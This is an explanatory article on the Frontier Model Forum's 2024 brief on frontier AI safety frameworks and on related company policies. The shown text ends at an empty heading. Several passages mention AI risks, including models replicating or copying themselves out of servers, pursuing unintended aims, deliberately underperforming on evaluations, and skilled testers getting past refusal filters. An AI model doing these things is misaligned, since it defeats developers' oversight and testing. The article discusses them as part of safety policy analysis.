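# The Frontier Model Forum's Issue Brief on Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

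## How the brief came to be written, 2023 to November 2024

The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* is a short issue brief on what an AI company should put in its policy for finding, assessing and limiting severe risks from its most advanced models. Such a policy is generally called a safety framework, though companies use various titles for their own. The Forum, a non-profit funded by leading AI companies, published the brief on 8 November 2024, when its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It recommends five components: risk identification, thresholds, assessments, mitigation and governance. The brief covers frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and deals mainly with the risks of cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear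 (CBRN) weapons.

### The if-then idea

A safety framework is based on a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if necessary to put them in place. The condition is usually a capability threshold, a specified ability that the developer considers unacceptably risky without safeguards. A developer could instead set a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, but the early frameworks mostly used capabilities as a proxy for risk.

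Karnofsky's worked example starts from a threat model, a description of how a particular actor or failure could turn a model's abilities into harm. In this one, someone without expertise wants to build a chemical or biological weapon and uses the model in place of a human adviser. The model crosses the threshold if it can advise that person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A model with that ability needs two safeguards. Even determined users must reliably fail to get the advice from it, and its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) must be stored where a terrorist group is very unlikely to get them. Both are needed because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot provide both should not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice probably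 means pausing development once warning signs appear.

All this depends on knowing when a model has reached the threshold. The ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run this experiment, because it could produce a real weapon. Developers instead rely on safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or whether its safeguards work. Most evaluations in 2024 used tasks much easier than the real one. A poor score on biology questions is reassuring, because a model that does badly on them is unlikely to replace a biologist, but a good score is much weaker evidence that the model could do so. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, in which developers introduce safeguards when tests suggest the threshold is near, before anyone has shown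 that the model has crossed it.

The conditional form is also politically useful. People who expect dangerous abilities soon can sign the same promise as people who think such abilities will never arrive, since the second group thinks it will have to do little beyond some testing. This probably helps explain why companies and governments adopted the form so quickly. It also means that a company's signature is weak evidence of what it would do if the condition were met.

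### From METR to Google DeepMind

The idea came from ARC Evals, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities and now goes by the name METR. It set out the concept on 26 September 2023 in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), crediting the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content. METR wanted a developer to state five things:

- the abilities that would make further scaling unsafe
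- the protections it needs to contain them
- how it will test for early warnings
- whether it is prepared to pause if protections fall behind
- how outsiders can check that it keeps its word

The fourth item is now called a pause commitment, a promise to stop or restrict development or deployment when safeguards are inadequate. METR allowed a developer to keep scaling despite this commitment if it judged its rivals' scaling unacceptably dangerous, had exhausted other ways of preventing it, and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. After readers worried that it was offering such policies in place of regulation, it edited the text a month later to say that it was not.

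Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, a week before METR's essay, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which covers systems with early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe, or if it achieved a 50% success rate on tasks testing whether it could replicate on its own. Anthropic (2023) used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures did not keep up with its models.

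A footnote in that policy bears on a continuing dispute about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and other models already make possible. Anthropic measured misuse against a baseline of search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom", so that a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable.

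OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with its Preparedness Framework (Beta). The company would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomy, once before mitigations and once after to measure residual risk. It would deploy a model only if the post-mitigation rating was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. In the CBRN category, "high" covered a model that let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a threat. Aleksander Madry, the company's head of preparedness, said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), "We really need to have science." The science was still limited, and OpenAI described its own estimates of the levels above "low" as speculative.

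By then the British government was promoting the same approach under the name "responsible capability scaling", which Anthropic welcomed in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. Google DeepMind also used that name when it announced its own version on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explains that the company works out how a model could cause severe harm in a given domain, then defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in that harm. "Early warning evaluations" are meant to alert the company before a model reaches that level. The first levels covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. This was the loosest of the three company frameworks. Karnofsky points out that, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not specify which mitigations went with which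 level, leaving the choice to case-by-case judgement. Dragan and colleagues called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it fully in force by early 2025.

### The Seoul Commitments

Google DeepMind's announcement came days before the AI Seoul Summit, where, as Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported, the company planned to discuss it. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, here called the Seoul Commitments. The signatories included all six Forum members as well as firms from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The undertakings are voluntary. In plain words, and following the text in the UK government's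 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies will:

1. Assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training, taking account of outside evaluations where appropriate.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close their models come. Trusted actors, including home governments as appropriate, should have a say.
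3. Explain how they will find and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They will continue only if they judge that residual risk stays below it and, in the extreme, will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in their ability to do all of this, and keep checking that the mitigations are adequate.
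6. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources inside the company for keeping the first five promises.
7. Report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or disclose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors, as appropriate.
8. Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

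The fourth commitment is the strongest, but it lets the company decide whether residual risk is below the threshold. The second also lets companies define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context or other factors, so long as someone can assess whether a model has breached them. Signatories therefore knew that they had to publish a framework within nine months and roughly what it had to address, but they had no template to follow. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, said the Forum looked forward to working with others to "turn the commitments into practice".

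### The Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, tasked it with identifying best practices, advancing safety research and sharing information with governments and others. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul announcement, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*.

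Some observers saw the Forum as a lobby. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, described it as a trade organization whose purpose was to craft new regulations and policies. The Forum states in *Our mission* that it does not engage in lobbying. It is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues, and it sends comments to US agencies. In September 2024, for example, it commented on draft federal guidance on managing the misuse of AI models. Whether or not this counts as lobbying, companies use the Forum to work out shared positions on rules that may one day bind them.

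The Forum's members fund and oversee it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, which is little compared with what its members spend on AI. It lists a board of six, one from each member company. The board members from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI work in policy or public affairs. Microsoft's is its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's is a director at its cloud division. When the Forum appointed Meserole, formerly of the Brookings Institution, in October 2023, it also planned an advisory board to help guide its strategy, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023), but the annual report does not mention one.

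In September 2024, two months before the brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* required applicants to have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. They also had to disclose guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the models' risks, and show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a deployment. They then had to support the Forum financially for at least three years. Disclosing "guidelines" was evidently less demanding than publishing a safety framework, since half the members had not yet published one.

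The brief belongs to the workstream on frameworks, one of several at the Forum. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* describes the aim as refining the concept, establishing best practices and guiding companies in implementing them. The brief is third in the workstream's list of publications, after a 2023 paper on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and a July 2024 brief on safety evaluations.

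### What is known of the drafting

The Forum says the brief draws on the Seoul Commitments, the frameworks its members had published, and "expert input". It calls the brief "a preliminary consensus among member firms" and acknowledges that other approaches might also meet the commitments.

The Forum has disclosed little else about how the brief was written. The brief lists no authors, and the Forum mentions no meetings, no outside reviewers and no vote or sign-off by the members. It has said more about other work. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from July 2024, attributes its series to interviews and workshops with safety experts from member firms. According to the annual report, three briefs on biological risk came from working groups of internal and external experts that met every two months. The components brief may have had a similar process, but nothing the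 Forum has published shows that it did. The Forum describes the workstream as a whole only as drawing "heavily" on member firms and external experts.

In the footnotes, the Forum matches each component to numbered Seoul Commitments, though it mistakenly attributes the sentence about consulting home governments to the first commitment instead of the second. It also cites METR's 2023 essay, a 2024 paper on thresholds by Koessler and colleagues, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which compares the company frameworks that existed at the time. These works are the only expert input that a reader can trace, and the citations don't show whether the Forum consulted the people who wrote them.

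The three sources are also less independent than they look. Anthropic built its policy on METR's idea, OpenAI acknowledged the responsible scaling policies that came before its own, and METR's comparison draws on the frameworks of those two companies and Google DeepMind. Their agreement shows that one approach had spread through a small group of organizations, but it is weak evidence that the approach works.

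Only three of the Forum's six members had published a framework when the brief came out. The Forum acknowledges that "only a handful of firms" had done so, and cites four frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a coding start-up outside the Forum. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were party to the brief's consensus about frameworks before they had published their own, with the Paris deadline three months away. Even the published frameworks were provisional. OpenAI's was a beta, Google DeepMind was still working towards full implementation, and Anthropic had replaced its original text with a new version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) on 15 October, little more than three weeks before the brief.

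## What the brief recommends, component by component

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* is only a few pages long, and its recommendations vary in strength. A framework "should" contain some things and "may" contain others, and firms "should consider" a few more. Even "should" is only advice, since the brief sets no penalty for ignoring it. The table sorts the recommendations by this wording and lists the Seoul Commitments that the footnotes match to each component.

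| Component | "Should" | "May" or "should consider" | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Analyse CBRN and cyber risks; explain how the firm will get an accurate picture of them | Nothing specific | 1 |
| Thresholds | Define clear capability or risk thresholds; give reasons for them; disclose outside input, as appropriate | Use estimates of likelihood or severity | 2 |
| Assessments | Set out how, when and how often the firm will assess its models | Explain the timing; commit to publishing information about the results | 1 and 2 |
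| Mitigation | Describe the measures for each threshold, as far as is safe; keep checking that they are adequate | Set criteria for when a model is safe to train or deploy again | 3, 4 and 5 |
| Governance | Specify oversight and a process for updates, as appropriate; say how outsiders helped develop the framework, if they did | List compliance commitments; describe approvals for changes; say when updates will be public | 6, 7 and 8 |

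To see how far these recommendations determine what a company does, suppose a company is training a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen. Someone who has taken one introductory biology course gets much further with the model than with a search engine.

### Risk identification

The brief recommends that every framework cover CBRN weapons and cyber attacks. It also recommends that companies explain how they plan to assess the risks accurately, for example by threat modelling, and describes expertise in each area as "paramount" in a footnote. The company with the pathogen model therefore can't leave biological weapons out of its framework. But it chooses its own threat model, and a company worried about lone amateurs will run different tests from one worried about state laboratories.

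This list of weapons was wider than that of one Forum member, Google DeepMind, whose *Frontier Safety Framework* had thresholds only for biological threats. The framework listed chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as candidates for a later version, although the company already tested for them.

Autonomy is not on the required list. The Forum says it may emerge as a further domain, but that there is no broad consensus yet on which domains to add. Yet all four frameworks the Forum cites dealt with autonomy in some form. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made it one of four tracked categories, on the grounds that a model able to copy itself out of the company's servers would be very difficult to control. Magic's policy covered autonomous replication and automated AI research, according to METR.

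But the companies disagreed about what the danger was. Google DeepMind defined autonomy as a misuse risk, in which someone exploits a model's ability to act alone, and left misaligned AI for future work. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even if nobody meant to misuse them. By October 2024 it had downgraded autonomous replication from a threshold that triggers stronger safeguards to a checkpoint that triggers more testing. The three members without frameworks may have had doubts of their own, and Meta's later framework covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks. So the Forum's statement about consensus is defensible, but it means that a framework can meet the brief in full without covering anything a model might do on its own.

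### Thresholds

The brief recommends that a framework define clear thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes capability thresholds as current best practice and as a proxy for risk. A company can test whether a model gives a novice useful advice, but estimating how many attacks would follow is much harder, because that also depends on how many people want to carry one out and what other obstacles they face. Companies may still base thresholds on estimates of likelihood or severity, and the Forum promised later briefs on the merits of each type of threshold.

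The firm has the most freedom in deciding where to set the threshold. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the pathogen model could rate "high" if the novice needs some basic training, or "critical" if the novice could be anyone. A "high" rating would delay only deployment until safeguards were in place, while a "critical" rating would also delay further development. Google DeepMind asked whether a model "significantly" enables a non-expert compared with other means, but gave no figure.

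A less cautious company could set its threshold at a model that carries out the whole process without human help. The pathogen model would then fall below the threshold, and none of the required safeguards would apply. Under the brief, the company should still explain why it chose that threshold, but the brief gives no criteria for rejecting a bad explanation.

The Seoul Commitments would constrain this company somewhat more. In the text published by the UK government, signatories promise to accompany their thresholds with specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk, a promise the Forum left out. Examples are useful because words like "significantly" can be interpreted in many ways. A company that had publicly given a novice with a pathogen as an example of intolerable risk would find it hard to decide otherwise after building the model. The Forum also omitted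 the promise that thresholds will align with relevant international agreements. Signatories undertook to define thresholds with input from trusted actors, whereas the Forum only asks firms to disclose, "as appropriate", how they received input.

### Assessments

A framework should describe how the firm will tell when a model has met or passed a threshold, including its approach to safety evaluations, and state when and how often it will assess models. The Forum gives assessment before deployment only as an example of timing, whereas every Seoul signatory promised it. Signatories also promised to monitor how close a model is to a threshold and to consider outside evaluations as appropriate, but the brief mentions neither under this component.

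The Forum's example of how often to assess risks is "every 2x, 4x, or 6x increase in capabilities on relevant dimensions". These numbers match the intervals in the frameworks of three members, OpenAI (2x), Anthropic (4x) and Google DeepMind (6x). But the companies were measuring effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, rather than capabilities. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given performance, a training run of the same size counts as twice as much effective compute.

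Capabilities have no comparable scale. A model that scores 20% on a biology test can double its score to 40%, but it can't increase it sixfold, and nobody knows what it would mean for a model to be six times better at advising a novice. Google DeepMind estimated that a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to a model only about 2 to 2.5 times larger, which suggests how much these measures can differ. The brief's wording may come from Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which, as quoted by METR, calls for a full assessment when a model's automated test results in dangerous areas improve markedly, but defines that improvement as at least a fourfold rise in effective compute. The Forum seems to have kept the numbers but dropped effective compute as the unit. This was probably a simplification, not an attempt to loosen the rule, but a firm that copied the example literally would have an interval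 it could not measure.

The choice of interval makes a considerable difference. If a company assesses its models every time effective compute grows by a factor *r*, the number of assessments during a 64-fold increase is the largest whole number *n* for which *rⁿ* is no more than 64. Since 2⁶ and 4³ both equal 64, the 2x rule triggers six assessments and the 4x rule three. The 6x rule triggers two, because 6² is 36 and 6³ is 216. (OpenAI's text says "more than" 2x, treated here as 2x.)

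The companies also had time-based triggers, which the Forum's example omits. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that the 64-fold increase takes two years.

| Framework | Compute interval | Assessments over a 64-fold increase | Time interval | Assessments over two years from time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2x | 6 | None fixed | – |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | 3 | 3 months | 8 |
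| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | 2 | 3 months of fine-tuning | 8 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x | 3 | 6 months | 4 |

At that pace, fixed time intervals would trigger more assessments than compute growth would at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A firm that adopted only the brief's compute multiples would therefore test less often than either company. OpenAI set no fixed interval, but it promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

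A long interval between assessments can be safe if the evaluations give enough warning. If the pathogen ability emerged just after an assessment, effective compute could grow almost sixfold before Google DeepMind's compute rule required another. The company planned for this gap by designing its early warning evaluations so that a model would trigger them while it was still more than a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the dangerous level. The Forum asks firms to state the interval but doesn't mention the safety buffer it depends on.

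Finally, the brief recommends that firms "consider committing" to publish information about their assessments, while watching for information hazards and evaluation contamination. Contamination happens when test questions become public and later models learn the answers in training, so their scores no longer measure ability.

### Mitigation

For each threshold, a framework should describe the measures that will reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The Forum limits this to what firms can disclose without making the measures less effective, which is reasonable because a detailed account of a filter can help people get around it. The brief mentions security measures to prevent model theft and deployment measures to prevent misuse, but only as examples, whereas Seoul signatories specifically promised to explain how they would implement robust security controls for unreleased model weights.

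The pause commitment is the most important sentence in this component and the one that departs furthest from its source, the Seoul commitments. If a model passes a threshold and firms lack effective safeguards, they promise "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" for as long as the safeguards are missing. The brief has no equivalent of the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model at all in the extreme case. Restricting development can mean slowing it down, and "such as" allows firms to do something else instead.

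Suppose the company's filters block most requests for help with the pathogen, but skilled testers get past them after a few days. The company decides whether these filters count as "effective". If it concludes that they don't, it could stop work on the model or release it only to vetted biologists. It could also keep the model for its own researchers, because the sentence covers only *public* deployment. Members already differed on how to treat internal use. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted misuse by a company's own staff as a deployment risk, and Google DeepMind's stricter mitigation levels included monitoring of large-scale internal use. OpenAI, however, defined deployment as release for external impact.

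The brief's summary table is firmer than its text here. It calls for firms to state a commitment to "pause development or deployment to the public" if the risk remaining after mitigation is too high. But the table has "or" where the text has "and", so a firm could follow the table's recommendation by withholding a model from the public while continuing to train it.

The Frontier Model Forum also claims that this commitment is present in "all existing safety frameworks". That depends on what the commitment is:

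- **OpenAI** had fixed limits on both deployment and further development, although it called pausing a last resort.
- **Anthropic**, in the October 2024 policy, promised to pause training of models as capable as one whose security requirements it could not yet meet. It also allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and expected stronger restrictions to be rare.
- **Google DeepMind** would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early warning evaluations. A pause was thus one of two options.
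- **Magic** promised to halt development if its dangerous-capability evaluations weren't ready in time, and to delay or pause it in the worst case if a model passed a red line.
- **Naver**, a South Korean signatory whose framework was also out but which the Forum does not cite, said that it should deploy systems only with proven safeguards. It made no promise to stop development.

In March 2025, METR counted conditions for halting deployment in eight of twelve published policies and conditions for halting development in seven. Of the five companies above, Magic was missing from the first count and Naver from the second. Magic's omission is debatable, because METR itself had noted in August 2024 that Magic committed not to deploy frontier coding models without first evaluating them and putting mitigations in place. Even so, the Forum's claim holds only in the loose sense of "appropriate action",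 because not every existing framework committed the company to halt both development and deployment.

The brief also recommends that a framework explain how the firm will keep checking that its mitigations are adequate. The framework may set out criteria for deciding that a model is safe to train or deploy after all. Making these criteria optional is a weakness. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the company with the pathogen model resumed work because it had fixed the filters or because a competitor had released something similar.

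### Governance

The governance component has the softest wording of the five. Frameworks "may" list commitments that ensure internal compliance, and only "to the extent feasible and not covered by other governance materials". They should specify internal and external oversight "as appropriate", a process for updating the framework, and any events that would trigger an update. Firms should consider noting when they will publish material changes. The wording in the summary table is again a little firmer: firms should simply outline compliance measures and state commitments to transparency. The Forum left the details of both to future briefs.

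The footnotes match this component to the last three Seoul Commitments, but the brief leaves out much of their content. Signatories promised to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, which the brief does not recommend. They also promised to give trusted actors, including their home governments, more detail than they publish, as appropriate, but the brief mentions home governments only as a possible source of advice on thresholds. The UK government text has companies explain publicly how and why their approaches change, while the brief has them only consider when to announce updates.

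The brief is also narrower on the role of outsiders. In a footnote, the Forum quotes the eighth Seoul Commitment, which extends to outside checks on whether a company keeps to its framework. But the accompanying recommendation covers only how external actors helped to *develop* the framework. A company could follow it by consulting a few academics at the drafting stage and saying so, even if no one outside ever checked what the company did afterwards.

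Two members had already promised more than this. OpenAI's framework provided for audits of its evaluations by independent third parties and let the board reverse decisions by management. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, as quoted by METR, included:

- a named officer responsible for the policy
- an anonymous channel through which staff could report breaches
- an outside review of procedural compliance roughly once a year
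- notice to the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protections

If Anthropic had built the pathogen model, its board and the US government would both have learned of the problem. The brief itself lets the company decide who hears about it. A framework could contain everything the Forum says it should and still allow the chief executive to judge the filters good enough and release the model.

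### METR's list

The Forum refers readers to METR's *Common Elements* for examples of each component. The August 2024 version has eight headings: covered threat models, model weight security, deployment mitigations, conditions for halting development and deployment, full capability elicitation, timing and frequency of evaluations, accountability, and updates. METR revised the document in November 2024, the month the Forum published the brief. The revision kept the eight headings but replaced the excerpts from Anthropic's first policy with ones from its October policy.

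Most of METR's eight elements fit easily into the Forum's five components. Weight security, deployment mitigations and halting conditions come under mitigation, and accountability and updates come under governance. The Forum also asks for things that METR did not list separately, notably a rationale for each threshold, a requirement that comes from the Seoul commitments.

The brief has no real counterpart to capability elicitation, the effort to find out the most a model can do. METR warned that without it, evaluations may significantly underestimate a model's capabilities, since fine-tuning, better prompts and software tools can improve performance after the test. A model trained to refuse may also appear harmless until someone finds a way around the refusals. The brief's summary table partly addresses this by specifying that assessments should take place before mitigations. But a company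 could still test the pathogen model without its filters, not try to fine-tune it or give it tools, and record a low score. OpenAI had promised to test versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse, and Anthropic had promised to account for the resources a realistic attacker would have.

### The case for flexibility

There were good reasons not to be too prescriptive in November 2024. Nobody had built the models that the higher thresholds describe. Anthropic compared its policy to "building the airplane while flying it", and thought that safety measures defined in advance for every future level would almost certainly not last. It backed away from its replication threshold after a year, which supports this view, because a detailed industry standard written in 2023 might have made that threshold compulsory. Google DeepMind said it kept its mitigations illustrative because dangerous abilities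 are often close to beneficial ones, and because the risk of misuse depends on how a company deploys the model. For example, a filter that suits a public chatbot could make the same model useless to a vaccine laboratory.

The qualifier "as appropriate" appears six times in the brief's text on the five components, but it was already in the Seoul Commitments, a shorter document that uses it four times. There it applies to testing before and during training, outside evaluations and the involvement of governments, but not to the promise to assign roles and resources. In the brief, three of the six uses are under governance, and one of those applies to oversight itself.

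Scientific uncertainty is a strong reason to let firms choose their thresholds and tests, but a much weaker reason for the gaps in governance. A company does not need better science to name the person responsible for its framework, assess a model before release or tell its government that a model has crossed a threshold. A company can also combine flexibility with a deadline, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it left its fourth safety level undefined but committed to define the evaluations for that level before training any model at the third. The Forum could have asked every firm for a similar commitment without saying where the thresholds should be.

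## What the Forum and its members did with the components, 2025 and 2026

In the brief, the Forum promised further work on the merits of different thresholds, the timing of assessments, governance and transparency. It dealt with thresholds within three months and covered timing in part of a longer report. Its work on the other two has been patchy. The Forum had said that future briefs might cover how a company makes its own staff follow its framework, but its publication list, which runs to the end of July 2026, has no title devoted to this.

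On transparency, the Forum published a brief in March 2025 about reporting the results of biological safety evaluations. According to the Forum's annual report, the brief sorts results into those to make public, those to share only with trusted experts and those that companies should keep private. The same month, members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum published a brief on incident reporting in May 2026. These are useful, but outsiders can't use them to find out whether a company has kept to its framework. The Forum has developed governance less than the other four components.

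### Four kinds of threshold

The promised comparison came out on 7 February 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes four approaches:

- **Compute thresholds** use the amount of computation that went into training. They are easy to measure, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and some large models are harmless. The Forum would use them only as a first filter.
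- **Risk thresholds** limit the probability and size of the harm itself. Aviation regulators do this when they set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They have decades of data on how aircraft fail, and AI developers have nothing comparable.
- **Capability thresholds** name an ability, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen.
- **Outcome thresholds** start from a result the company will not tolerate. The company writes scenarios that lead to it and tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" one. The Forum took this approach from Meta, which had published it four days earlier.

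The Forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" because they track danger better than compute does and are easier to measure than risk. But they don't account for context. A pathogen model whose weights anyone can download is far more dangerous than an equally capable one that only vetted biologists can use. The Forum also didn't specify how a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold, and it still listed this as an open question a year later.

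The Forum held a side event at the Paris summit that month, "Securing the Future of AI: Harmonizing Frameworks and Approaches". It covered the core components of a framework, then open questions about design and possible steps towards global standards. The annual report lists ten panellists but not their affiliations or what they said, so it is hard to tell whether the event changed anyone's framework.

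### From components to practice

On 22 April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum introduced a series of technical reports by listing the same five components, with slightly different names. The pause commitment no longer appeared under mitigation and remained only as a mention of "development constraints" under thresholds. The Forum said that companies agreed on the broad structure of a framework but varied significantly in how they carried it out, and the series was meant to reduce that variation.

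The first report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes three ways to find out what a model can do. A relative assessment compares it with an older model. If the new one scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model the company has already judged safe, the company can usually stop there. A bottleneck assessment tests the model for a particular skill that experts think most attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. A threat simulation comes closest to the experiment that Karnofsky said nobody could run. Novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the company compares their success rates.

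The pathogen model from the previous section would probably go through all three. It would be too capable for the first to clear, it would remove the bottleneck in the second, and the third would measure how much more a novice could do with its help.

This report also covers how to bring out a model's full abilities, which was the brief's largest technical omission. It advises developers to check whether a low score reflects a real limit, a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance by the model. It also lists factors that should affect when a company tests, including the planned increase in a model's size and whether the company can reverse a deployment, which is possible for a model it hosts but not for weights that people have downloaded.

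The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from 30 June, sorts safeguards into five types:

- limiting what a model knows, for example by filtering its training data
- training it to refuse harmful requests and to behave well when working alone
- detecting and blocking misuse
- controlling who has access, and to what
- helping governments and others to defend themselves

The Forum acknowledges that some of these safeguards are weak. A user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, and a little fine-tuning may restore knowledge that a developer has tried to remove from a model. The Forum calls it "an open question" whether training can reliably make a model behave as intended. Companies therefore use several layers of safeguards and test them separately and together. The report does not cover organisational security, governance or safety culture.

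The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) is the report closest to the promised work on outside checks. Outside assessors can confirm a company's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. For instance, they might rerun the tests if a company reports that its model falls just below a dangerous threshold. This is more specific than the brief, which called for external oversight "as appropriate" without describing what that might involve. But the Forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" and says that such assessment does not replace internal processes. It also excludes wider auditing. The report does not require the company to hold back the pathogen model if assessors find that its filters are weak.

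### Autonomy and acceptable risk

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, published on 18 June 2025, is the most important of the series because it revises the brief on two points and reveals a disagreement that the brief had not mentioned.

The first revision concerns autonomy. In November 2024 the Forum found no broad consensus on adding risk domains beyond CBRN and cyber. Seven months later it saw consensus "emerging" on a third, advanced autonomous behaviour. This covers systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and systems that speed up AI research so much that governance can't keep pace. The change is limited, because the Forum says only that every member's framework covers at least two of the three domains. A member can therefore leave out autonomy, as Meta did. The Forum also acknowledges that autonomy has no historical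 precedents or established methods of assessment.

The Forum offers four tests for whether a risk belongs in a framework. The model must add to the risk that existing tools already pose, the harm must be severe and widespread, there must be a credible path to it, and the harm must be fast or irreversible. For severity, the Forum suggests harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, while Anthropic's 2023 policy referred to hundreds of billions.

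The second revision splits the threshold in two. An *enabling capability threshold* is an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without further safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology". If a model crosses it, the company uses an *acceptable development or deployment threshold* to judge whether the residual risk is low enough to continue developing the model or to deploy it. The pathogen model clearly crosses the first threshold, so whether the company may release it depends on the second, and therefore on how well the model's filters work.

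Treating criteria for resuming work as a normal part of a framework is an improvement on the original brief, which made them optional. But the members' criteria are vague. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" harm. The Forum adds that judgements about this threshold also take account of how resilient society is, which is even harder to measure. It concedes that developers shouldn't decide alone how much risk is acceptable and calls for public discussion, but it proposes no way for companies to use the result in their decisions.

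### Fixed baselines and risk creep

To call a risk acceptable, a company has to compare it with a baseline. The baseline can be fixed, such as the world of 2023, or it can move as new tools and models come out, as it does in assessments of marginal risk.

The Forum sees problems with both fixed baselines and marginal risk. A company with a fixed baseline may hold back a model while others release similar ones with weaker safeguards, and may be unable to keep doing so without common standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Marginal risk allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each model adds too little risk to breach a limit but the additions build up. A careless developer can also shift the baseline for everybody by releasing a dangerous model.

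Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every company accepts a model that raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by up to 20%, and that each new model raises it by 10% over the models already available. Every release passes when compared with those models, but the second fails when compared with the original level, because 1.1² is 1.21, an increase of 21%. After ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰), although no company has broken its own rule.

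Judging a model by its marginal risk makes sense for a single decision, because withholding the model does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help from one that anyone can download. But every company can use this argument in turn. The Forum suggests that developers could commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to check. That would stop a company from falling behind its peers, but it would not stop the risk from growing if the baseline was too low.

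### A partial consensus on cyber attacks

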